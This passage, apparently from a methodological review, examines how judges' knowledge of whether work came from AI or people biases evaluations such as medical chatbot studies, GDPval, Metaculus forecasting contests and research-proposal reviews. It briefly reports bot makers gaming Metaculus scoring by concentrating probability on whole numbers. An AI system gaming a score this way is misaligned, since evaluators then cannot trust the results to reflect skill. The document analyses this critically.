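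If all the teams that didn't report whether they blinded their judges had done so, the share of teams using blinded judges would be 85%. If none had, it would be 29%. The true share seems more likely to be near 29%, because blinding takes effort and teams that do it usually mention it. Kahan and colleagues found the same omission in about half of the medical trials they examined.

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) found a lower figure in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. Only 16 of the 137 studies they reviewed (11.7%) described blinding, and none described randomizing the order of the answers. They published after Tam's team but searched for studies in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the lower figure isn't evidence that practice has got worse.

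Both counts include studies where blinding could have achieved little. Tam and colleagues describe one in which experts rated ChatGPT's suggestions for forty ear, nose and throat patients. The study included no human suggestions, so blinding could not have hidden from the experts that AI wrote what they were rating. Blinding seems more common in direct comparisons of AI with people, at least on empathy, where nearly all the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed had blinded judges.

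The panels are also small. Most of the studies in Tam's review had 20 judges or fewer, and those on clinical decision support had a median of two. If one judge on a panel of two recognises the chatbot's style, half of the scores come from that judge.

### GDPval

Both reviews cover medicine only. The best-documented comparison across other professions is GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a slide deck. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and the benchmark compares the AI systems' work with theirs.

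The published results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which typically take a professional about five hours each. OpenAI gave another professional from the same occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. The graders also had to explain their rankings, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each AI model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

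The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. (Patwardhan and colleagues also describe this as "just over half", which must be a slip. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of the benchmark, has "just under half".)

The 47.6% figure counts every tie as a success for the AI, so graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. If two contestants were equally good and tied in a tenth of comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of the time. Parity on this measure is therefore above 50%, and Claude fell short of it by more than 2.4 percentage points. The sampling error is about 1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how similar the nine results for each task are.

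Pairs of experienced professionals judging which piece of work was better agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The 71% includes half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell from a person's and less likely to win.

### Em dashes and black squares

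OpenAI blinded the graders in GDPval by removing the models' names from the filenames. It left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work being judged. In a footnote, Patwardhan and colleagues concede that graders may still have been able to identify the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

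The paper doesn't report a guess test, so we don't know how many graders could tell which work was by AI. The graders presumably knew that some of it was. Those who ranked several models' work alongside one professional's may also have spotted the professional's as the odd one out.

The numbers in the earlier sections are enough to estimate how much this could matter. The table shows what Claude's 47.6% would have been with perfect blinding, counting ties as wins. It uses two possible values for the graders' bias: 0.25 standard deviations, as for the readers of Queneau, and 0.65, in the middle of the range for the online workers in the study by Zhu and colleagues. It also uses two possible values of pA − pH for how well the graders recognised AI work: 0.05, as for the inexperienced readers tested by Russell and colleagues, and 0.89, as for the frequent users of AI.

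| Graders' bias | If they rarely recognised AI work | If they nearly always did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 against AI | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| 0.65 against AI | 48.5% | 63.6% |
| 0.25 in favour of AI | 47.2% | 41.4% |

The problem is negligible in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it determines who was ahead. Professionals who spend an hour on a comparison and have to justify their choice may well be less biased than people reading short passages online, but nobody has measured the bias of GDPval's graders.

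A bias of this size matters less when one side is well ahead. If a newer model won 70% of comparisons, a bias of 0.25 in either direction would put its true rate between about 64% and 75%, even if the graders nearly always recognised it. The doubt about blinding therefore applies mainly to Claude Opus 4.1's near-tie of 47.6%. That model dates from 2025, so its result is a poor guide to what current models would score.

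Some of the giveaways were also real faults. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which judges would mark down in a human professional's work too. OpenAI then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts, avoid emojis and unusual characters, and keep its text short. The black squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from better work, but the prompt also removed clues to the source. Asking judges to guess the source before and after the change would have helped to separate the two effects.

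Medical researchers can measure observer bias by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Patwardhan and colleagues came close to running this kind of study. They took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human and asked other professionals how bad the model's work was. The answer options referred to the model's work and the human's, so these graders presumably knew which was which. In 23% of ratings, they said the model's work was better.

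The unblinded professionals saw only GPT-5's losses, so any disagreement with the blinded group could only help GPT-5. Graders agree 71% of the time, so some reversals were bound to happen even if the unblinded professionals were no more lenient toward the AI. Had OpenAI also included GPT-5's wins, comparing the share of wins overturned with the share of losses overturned would have given an estimate of the bias.

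### What judges knew in other evaluations

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians and ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment. The researchers checked whether their blinding had worked and found that all three judges could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. They call this "de facto unblinding" and suggest that the judges knew ChatGPT's style from using it, and may have known from the study by Ayers and colleagues that its answers tend to be longer.

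The physicians won that comparison. If the judges identified nearly every answer, the result is close to what true labels would have produced, *D* + *b*, and a prejudice against AI would have helped the physicians by almost its full amount. The result may still be right, because ChatGPT's answers may have been recognisable partly for being worse. But a reader who saw only the word "blinded" would have trusted it too much, and most studies don't include the check that revealed the problem.

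Studies commonly use codes to hide the source of an answer, but judges may still be able to identify it. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* compared six chatbots on questions about mpox, a viral disease. The researchers replaced the chatbots' names with "Model 1" to "Model 6", removed obvious clues where they could, and had two physicians and three nurses judge the answers. They warn that the judges may still have recognised a chatbot from its style or how it presented its references.

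With fixed codes, a judge who identifies Model 3 from one answer can identify its answers to every other question. The researchers also didn't randomise the order of the six answers to each question, which could make a chatbot easier to follow from one question to the next. In GDPval, by contrast, a grader who saw Grok name itself in one document couldn't use that to identify its next one, unless the documents had some other feature in common. Drawing new codes for each question would take little effort and would make it harder for a judge who identified a model once to recognise its other answers.

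Other evaluations use the word "blinded" for something other than hiding the source of an answer. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 615 questions from business school cases. Another AI model scored the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 88.4% of the available credit, though it satisfied every checklist item on only 49.6% of the questions.

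Three trained people checked the automatic scores by writing their own checklists and grading a subset of the answers. Patel and colleagues call this procedure blinded because the three hadn't yet seen the AI's checklists or scores. This was a sensible precaution, since people who have seen a score tend to give a similar one. But AI models wrote all the answers, so there were no human answers to compare them with and no need to hide whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The scores measure how much of an instructor's solution the models reproduced, not whether the models beat business students, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a blinded comparison with people.

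A checklist probably allows less provenance bias than an overall preference does, because judges have less discretion in answering "Does the answer calculate the effect of a fall in the currency?" than in answering "Which answer is better?". But a checklist can miss merits that its writer didn't foresee.

### When the judge has a stake in the result

The judges in the drug-treatment study also co-wrote the article. The researchers point out that this may have influenced the scores, and that the study by Ayers and colleagues had a similar limitation. Brodeur and colleagues also used co-authors as graders in their emergency-room study. Co-authors are convenient judges because they are qualified, available and unpaid, but they often expect or want a particular result.

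Milder versions of this problem are very common. In 89 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed (65%), the investigators assessed the chatbot by their own opinion, without a guideline or other reference. Tam and colleagues found that the judges for clinical tasks mostly came from a single institution. A judge who works near the chatbot's developer may have no financial interest in the result, but will probably know what result the developer hopes for.

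In the simple model, an interest in the result affects *b*, knowledge of the source affects pA − pH, and the distortion is the product of the two. If a developer's employee would add one point to any work she believed was her company's, the distortion would be zero if she couldn't tell which work that was, and 0.89 points if she could tell as well as the frequent users of AI could. A disinterested judge who was equally good at recognising AI would add only the ordinary bias, perhaps 0.3 points on an empathy scale and probably against the AI.

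Good blinding is therefore much more important when judges have a stake in the result, and it makes such judges nearly harmless. Hiring outside judges reduces *b* but doesn't remove it, because outsiders have prejudices too.

The developers of *Thyro-GenAI*, a chatbot for questions about thyroid disease, wanted evaluators to use four chatbots through their real interfaces, so they couldn't hide the chatbots' names. Instead, they told the evaluators that the study involved four chatbots but not that the researchers had built one of them. This would stop evaluators from favoring that chatbot out of politeness, provided they didn't guess whose it was. But a chatbot built specially for thyroid disease might well make an evaluator wonder who built it and why they were being asked about it.

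The net effect of competing interests is harder to judge in GDPval. OpenAI designed the benchmark, recruited the graders and entered its own models. The graders were professionals judging whether AI could do their jobs, which gave them a reason to prefer the human work. These interests conflict, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. A competitor's model got the top score, which is some reassurance, because crude favouritism towards OpenAI would have put GPT-5 first.

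The clues in the footnote also differ between developers. A grader who associates em dashes with OpenAI and first-person phrasing with Anthropic could favour one company's work over the other's, which would distort the ranking of the models as well as the comparison with people. Having judges guess only whether a human or an AI produced the work would not detect this bias. When an evaluation compares models from different developers, judges should also guess which company's model produced the work.

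Blinding graders doesn't stop an evaluator's interests from influencing its choice of tasks, the tools it allows each model, or the results it publishes. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a set of preinstalled software, and ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer interface so that Claude could use its newest features for creating files. This seems like a fair attempt to show each model at its best, but an unfair setup would have affected the grades even if the graders didn't know which model they were grading.

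### What the reporting standards ask for

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers report them, and several groups have written reporting standards. The CHART Collaborative (2025) consulted 531 people for *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, which contains a checklist of 12 items with 39 parts. One part covers whether evaluators were "blinded to the identity" of the chatbots.

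Taken literally, CHART's item on blinding covers whether judges knew which chatbot wrote an answer, but not whether they knew that a chatbot rather than a person wrote it. The mpox study could report that its judges didn't know which chatbot was which, although they may have known that every answer came from a chatbot. Researchers who compare a chatbot with physicians should therefore report more than the item requires. CHART's shorter checklist for abstracts omits the question about blinding, so people who read only the abstract may not learn whether the judges were blinded.

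STREAM is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria. When people grade open-ended answers, the report must at least describe the grading instructions and state whether the grading was blinded. In STREAM's sample text, which is more specific than CHART's item, the graders don't know "whether the answers were written by a model or human".

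STREAM assesses only how well a company reports its tests. A company that discloses that its graders knew the source meets the blinding requirement as fully as one that hid the source from its graders. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, because disclosure lets readers discount the result, but a high STREAM score is not evidence that the grading was fair.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were seven criteria that no report met, even in part. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These results don't show how many evaluations were blinded, because STREAM combines blinding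 with the grading instructions in one criterion, and a company could fail it by leaving out the instructions alone.

McCaslin and colleagues also draw on recommendations that Wei and colleagues published in 2025 about human baselines, the human scores that a model has to beat. One problem they cite from that work is claiming that a model performs "above human average" without saying which humans. Even perfectly blinded judges can't fix that, because the claim could mean that the model beat the average first-year student or the average specialist.

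*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) is newer than CHART and STREAM and goes further on blinding. It is for assessing how far to trust a study in which human judges evaluate a medical chatbot's answers. Its users check whether the judges were blinded to the source of the answers and whether the researchers tested that the blinding had worked, for example by having the judges guess the source.

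| | CHART | STREAM | Alberta tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reporting studies of health chatbots | Reporting companies' tests for chemical and biological risks | Assessing bias in studies of medical chatbots |
| Blinding | To which chatbot it was | Whether grading was blinded | To the source of the answers |
| Check that blinding worked | Not requested | Not requested | Requested |
| Interests | Authors' conflicts, funders' role | Graders' institutional affiliation | An additional consideration |

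The standards also differ in whose conflicts of interest they cover. CHART covers only those of a study's authors, so payments to a judge who isn't an author could go unreported. STREAM calls for information about the graders' institutions, which should show whether they work for the developer.

Ye and colleagues originally gave conflicts of interest their own section, but moved them to a list of additional considerations after peer review. They reasoned that a conflict of interest may lead to bias but isn't a separate way for bias to enter a result. This reasoning fits the simple model, in which an interest distorts a score only through what the judge believes about the source. It fits less well when the concern is a developer's choice of tasks and tools, although other parts of the Alberta tool cover where the questions came from and how the researchers selected the AI's answers.

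In a pilot, pairs of assessors applied the tool independently to 16 studies and agreed on 86.1% of their ratings. Agreement was only 68.8% on how researchers had selected the AI's answers. Some of the people who tested the tool had helped develop it, so outsiders may find it harder to use consistently.

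## Forecasting and other tasks scored without a judge

Researchers can avoid provenance bias in scoring by choosing a task that doesn't need a judge. Forecasting is the best-developed example. A forecaster says how likely an event is, and once the outcome is known, a formula compares the stated probability with what happened.

### How a forecast gets its score

The Brier score is the best-known formula for yes-or-no questions:

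Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores as follows:

- If the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Organisers average scores over many questions because a single score is weak evidence of skill. Even a good forecaster's 80% predictions should fail one time in five.

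Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The formula uses only the forecast and the outcome, so nobody's belief about the forecaster can change the score. In the simple model, *b* is zero and the observed lead is *D*, even if everyone knows which forecasts came from AI.

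Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, uses a logarithmic score to compare an AI team with a human team. If an event happens, the AI team's score against the human team is 100 × ln(AI probability / human probability), as *FutureEval Spring Results* explains. If it doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities of "no". The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which can't exceed 1.

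### Professionals against bots

Metaculus regularly compares its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, with AI forecasting programs, or bots. In summer 2026, a team of ten Pro Forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935) (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

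The table shows the bot team's score in each season that Wilson lists. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome on a question where the professionals gave that outcome 60%.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Statistically significant? | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 54.9% |
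| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 59.8% |

A tie doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. The summer *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots' equivalent of 60% could be anywhere from about 56% to 64%. The smaller gap in summer is not stronger evidence of parity than the spring result, which was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

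To keep the spring comparison fair, Metaculus chose the bot team by the bots' results on 198 questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. But the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half. The result therefore doesn't show how either side would do under the other's conditions.

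Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system won for the first time in September. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, a few weeks before the end, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies.

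The Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander warns that luck plays a large part. The winner of a large contest is usually both good and lucky, so one win doesn't show that laertes is the best forecaster. The comparison between teams is better evidence about professionals and bots in general.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting contests. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By July 2026 the organisers had concluded that AI had probably caught up (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

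Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says its own small sample of client work hasn't shown language models equalling its superforecasters. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which fits the results up to mid-2025 but not those of 2026.

### Where people still make the decisions

The formula removes judgement from the scoring, but people still decide what to ask. Metaculus drew the professionals' spring questions at random from the bots' questions, so nobody could pick ones that suited one side. But all the questions had to resolve within a few months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Good performance on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of events ten years away.

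Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to find out how well it does on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to score because the condition may never come true, and even if it does, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

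People also have to decide what happened. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament and dropped one of the professionals' 100 questions as ambiguous. A single decision can change the bots' average by more than the summer gap of 0.26 points. If the bots gave an event 90% and the professionals gave it 50%, then over 99 questions a "yes" would add about 0.6 points to the bots' average and a "no" would subtract about 1.6. An organiser who settles an unclear case after seeing the forecasts is an unblinded judge, even though a formula produces the final score.

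Scoring rules also require decisions. Some bot makers found they could raise their scores on certain numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same, so Metaculus changed the format of those questions. It also rejects numerical forecasts that fall almost entirely outside the permitted range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors.

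*The Copier Line* reports that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell 4.7 points in four months because the benchmark's reference point moved, although their adjusted score has stayed the same since July 2024. It also found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown. A forecaster could have beaten most of the field by copying that price. The resulting score would have been accurate, but not evidence of skill at predicting events.

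Labels become a problem again when people judge the reasoning behind a forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts about American politics from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. It names the source of every forecast, which could influence anyone who rates the reasoning.

One company's forecasts are from 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so a simple comparison of scores would favour the experts if important news broke in between. The experts also answered only six of the questions.

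### Whose forecast to follow

A forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and that person usually knows where it came from. Two well-known psychology papers reached opposite conclusions about how people treat forecasts from algorithms.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as business students' success from their application data. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

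Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, such as someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise it. The advice was the same for everyone, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

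Someone who guesses 150 pounds, gets advice of 170 and settles on 158 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for work relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

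The findings are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, while the aversion in the earlier paper appeared among people who had. The sign of *b* may therefore depend on what judges have recently seen, which is another reason not to use a correction from a different study.

Both papers predate chatbots, and newer findings go beyond a preference for algorithms. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which people could take two boxes, one of which held a guaranteed reward, or take only the other, Box B. The contents of Box B supposedly depended on which choice a predictor expected them to make. In one experiment, 41% gave up the guaranteed reward and took only Box B when the predictor was an AI system, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided the contents.

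In a later set of scenarios, people took the single box in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with no prediction. The human label therefore had more influence than the AI label. But participants had no record of either predictor's accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they trusted the AI too little or the expert too much.

Letting a language model choose wouldn't necessarily help. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) finds that these models have biases of their own.

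### Checking the judges against the outcome

A label experiment can show that belief about the source changed a score, but not which score was better. If readers like a story less when it is labeled as AI-written, there is no correct rating to compare theirs with. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, so Dietvorst and colleagues could establish that the model was more accurate and call their participants' choices mistaken.

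The same approach could settle part of the argument about whether judges should use the source. Researchers could show two groups of people pairs of forecasts, one by AI and one by a human, each with its reasoning. Only one group would be told which forecast was the AI's. Everyone would pick the forecast they trusted more, and the researchers would calculate the average Brier score of each group's picks once the outcomes were known.

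Suppose the informed judges picked human forecasts more often than the blinded judges did. Researchers running a label experiment would stop there and report a bias against AI. But if the informed judges' picks averaged 0.12 and the blinded judges' picks averaged 0.14 (lower is better), the labels helped, perhaps because the judges knew something true about the AI's weaknesses. If the averages were swapped, the labels led the informed judges to reject better forecasts. A third group given reversed labels would show how much of the change came from the labels alone.

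The result would go out of date as AI improved, so researchers would have to repeat the study. The study would also need many questions on which the two forecasts clearly differed, because choosing between 60% and 59.8% makes almost no difference to the score.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a related design. Participants received either helpful or mixed advice from another person or a language model, then made decisions and got feedback as they went. Researchers can therefore compare how much participants relied on each adviser with how good the advice was. However, the human and AI advisers made their own arguments, so a difference in reliance could come from how they argued as well as from what participants believed about them.

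### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can also be scored without a judge if they are written in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit. A program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, and the result is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Solutions to olympiad problems written in ordinary prose usually need a human marker.

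The check establishes that the proof is correct for the statement as written in the formal language. Someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an author mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd", the program would correctly accept a very short proof of a different statement, because any even number *n* is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and *n* − 1.

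A computer check also doesn't show whether a theorem is important, whether the proof helps anyone understand it, or whether the author has credited earlier work. In First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, about thirty expert referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Formal proofs could replace much of the human checking for correctness, but people would still need to judge exposition and attribution.

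The refereeing was double blind but, as in the mpox study, the judges may have known that AI had produced all the work. The project also published human solutions to the same problems, so blinded referees could mark both sets to compare how well people and AI systems explain mathematics.

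## How to design and report an evaluation

Evaluators who need human judges can prevent much of the distortion described so far, but they have to make the main decisions before anyone scores a piece of work. A sensible order is:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose the judges and decide what to tell them.
3. Remove features that reveal the source.
4. Collect the scores, and only then ask for guesses about the source.
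5. Report the scores and the guesses together, with an estimate of how far bias could have changed the result.

### State the claim

A comparison of AI and human work, such as one between chatbots and doctors, needs blinded judges to measure how good the work is, and judges who know the source to measure how people receive it when they have that information. Evaluators who write down in advance which claim they are testing can't later switch to the one the results support better.

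The claim also has to name what the judges will see. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected the blinded reviews of research proposals that the later execution study started from. The AI's lead on those proposals disappeared once researchers had carried them out, and better blinding wouldn't have helped anyone predict that.

Judging finished projects also cost far more than judging proposals. At the published rates, the people who wrote and reviewed the proposals earned about $27,000 in total. Those who carried out the ideas and reviewed the results in Si and colleagues' execution study would have earned about $123,000. An evaluator who can afford only a study of proposals should claim only that reviewers preferred the proposals.

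### Choose the judges and decide what to tell them

Even well-qualified judges may agree very little. Si and colleagues used half of each proposal's reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals, then checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 71.9% for papers submitted to a leading AI conference. When agreement is low, each piece needs several judges, and assumptions about its source have more room to influence their judgments.

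Judges shouldn't gain from the result, even in small ways. Of the 79 people who reviewed the proposals, 24 had also written one, and the five highest-scoring writers each won $1,000. Nobody reviewed their own proposal, but these 24 could improve their chances of winning by marking down other people's. This would have hurt the AI and the humans equally if the reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's proposals, but if they could, they had a reason to mark down only the humans'. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but using separate writers and reviewers would have removed the incentive.

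The reviewers also pledged not to use AI tools, a sensible rule now that a judge can easily hand the job to a chatbot.

Evaluators then have to decide whether to mention AI to the judges. Haverals and Martin didn't even ask their blinded readers whether they used AI themselves, in case the question made them suspicious. Not mentioning AI suits members of the public reading short passages. Professionals who use AI every day will probably suspect it anyway, so it may be better to tell them all that some of the work is by AI. They shouldn't be told how much, because they could then look for the odd one out. Either way, evaluators should publish the exact wording of what they told the judges.

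### Remove what gives the source away

Style normalisation means editing AI and human work into a common format before judging. The aim is to remove style cues, such as punctuation or layout, that reveal the source. The research proposals are a good example because Si and colleagues dealt with several kinds of cue:

- **Topic.** Each human writer chose one of seven topics, and the AI system produced a proposal on the same topic.
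- **Structure.** Everyone, including the AI system, followed the same template and saw the same sample proposal.
- **Wording.** A language model then edited every proposal into the same style, with instructions to change only wording and formatting.

The first author read each edited human proposal to make sure that no content had been lost. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI and human proposals apart were right 50% of the time.

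A small test can miss a real leak, though. Judges who guess correctly 60% of the time in the long run would still score 50% or less in about one in ten tests of fifty guesses. Length also remained a possible cue, since the AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the humans' 902, and the editing instructions didn't ask for equal lengths. Titles may be another. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, generated new proposals with nearly the same system and compared their titles with those of published papers. A simple program using only which words appeared could tell the two sets of titles apart with 94.2% accuracy. Published papers aren't proposals, so the figure may overstate how easily a reviewer could have told the AI's proposals from the humans'.

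The editing model also had contradictory instructions to keep all model names unchanged and to replace older versions of Claude or LLaMA with the latest one. Replacing outdated versions made some sense because they could reveal that a person had written the proposal. But using an outdated model is also a small flaw in a research plan, which the edit corrected.

Who does the editing matters even when the judges are blinded. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) points out that a blinded committee's verdict can still be biased if someone who knows the treatment wrote the summary it reads. In the proposal study, the first author knew which proposals were human because he had checked them, and he had expected the AI to win. (The paper discloses this, along with his two co-authors' expectation of no difference.)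 It is safer to have someone who doesn't know the sources compare every edited piece, AI and human, with its original and note additions as well as losses.

### When editing changes the work

Like cutting replies to the same length, style normalisation can remove a real merit, such as a chatbot's clear layout. It can also disadvantage the human work. Si and colleagues suspected that people write in a more engaging, informal tone, and they instructed the model to make informal wording more formal. A language model that edits both sets may make the human work sound more like the AI's, because the style it produces isn't neutral.

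The best compromise is to test both versions. One group of judges scores the original pieces, another scores the edited ones, and both groups guess the source afterwards. Suppose *b* is −0.3, and the AI leads by 0.8 points on the originals, where pA − pH is 0.6, and by 0.3 points on the edited pieces, where pA − pH is 0.1. Better blinding alone should have raised the AI's lead by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points. The lead fell by 0.5 points instead, so the editing must have reduced the AI's real advantage by about 0.65 points.

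An evaluator should say in advance whether the main test will use the original or the edited version. It should be the original for a product that people will use as it comes. Research ideas matter for their content, so the edited version is a better choice for them.

Editing can't always hide the source, as when students talk live with a human or AI tutor. Kahan and colleagues describe how two medical trials coped with a similar problem. In a trial of blood transfusions, everyone at a hospital knew which policy it was following, so the researchers stopped counting symptoms that called for judgement and counted only bleeding that doctors had confirmed by looking inside the patient or with a scan. In a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs, a patient's own doctor could order another drainage if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space. Below that level, the doctor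 had to agree the decision with a colleague who didn't know which treatment the patient had received.

A comparison of tutors could use a later exam instead of an observer's impression of the lesson. If the exam result were unclear, a second marker who hadn't seen the lesson could decide. An exam is a narrower measure, though, because it won't show whether a student enjoyed learning.

### Scores first, guesses second

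Judges should finish scoring every piece before anyone asks them to guess whether a human or an AI produced it. A judge who has to name the source of the first essay will look for signs of AI in the second. Once the scores are final, the evaluators can show the pieces again and collect the guesses.

Petroff and colleagues prefer to leave out the "can't tell" option, but doing so hides the difference between a judge who is certain and one who is guessing. In *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) suggest also asking people how confident they are.

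They also asked people how they had guessed which treatment they received. In their trial of tiny doses of psychedelic drugs, 55% said they had relied mainly on bodily sensations and 23% on mental or psychological benefits. Researchers could likewise ask judges of AI writing whether they noticed the punctuation or thought the piece was too good, or too bad, to be human. The judges' answers may be wrong, but they give some idea of whether each judge guessed the source before or after forming an opinion of the piece.

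The report should give the number of right and wrong guesses separately for the AI work and the human work, so that readers can calculate any index they like.

### A side experiment with labels

A guess test estimates how often judges recognised the source, but not how much that changed their scores. Evaluators can measure the effect on scores with a side experiment. They recruit new judges similar to the main ones and randomly assign them to see the same work with no labels, true labels or reversed labels. The judges have to be new because someone who has seen the labels can't be blinded again.

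As in the earlier label experiments, half the difference between the two labelled groups' results gives the size of the bias, and the midpoint estimates the result under perfect blinding.

An evaluation with three groups of judges needn't be expensive. Haverals and Martin paid 580 people $4.50 each for about 17 minutes' work, or $2,610 before fees to the recruitment website. After exclusions, the three groups had 186, 185 and 185 people, so uneven losses aren't a concern.

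Expert judges cost more. Evaluators need about 210 independent choices in each labelled group to have an 80% chance of detecting a swing of 13.7 percentage points, the size of the one for Queneau. At $25 a choice, the rate for one review of a research proposal, the two groups would cost about $10,500. The measured swing would still have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, which is precise enough to show whether these judges have a large bias but not to correct a close result.

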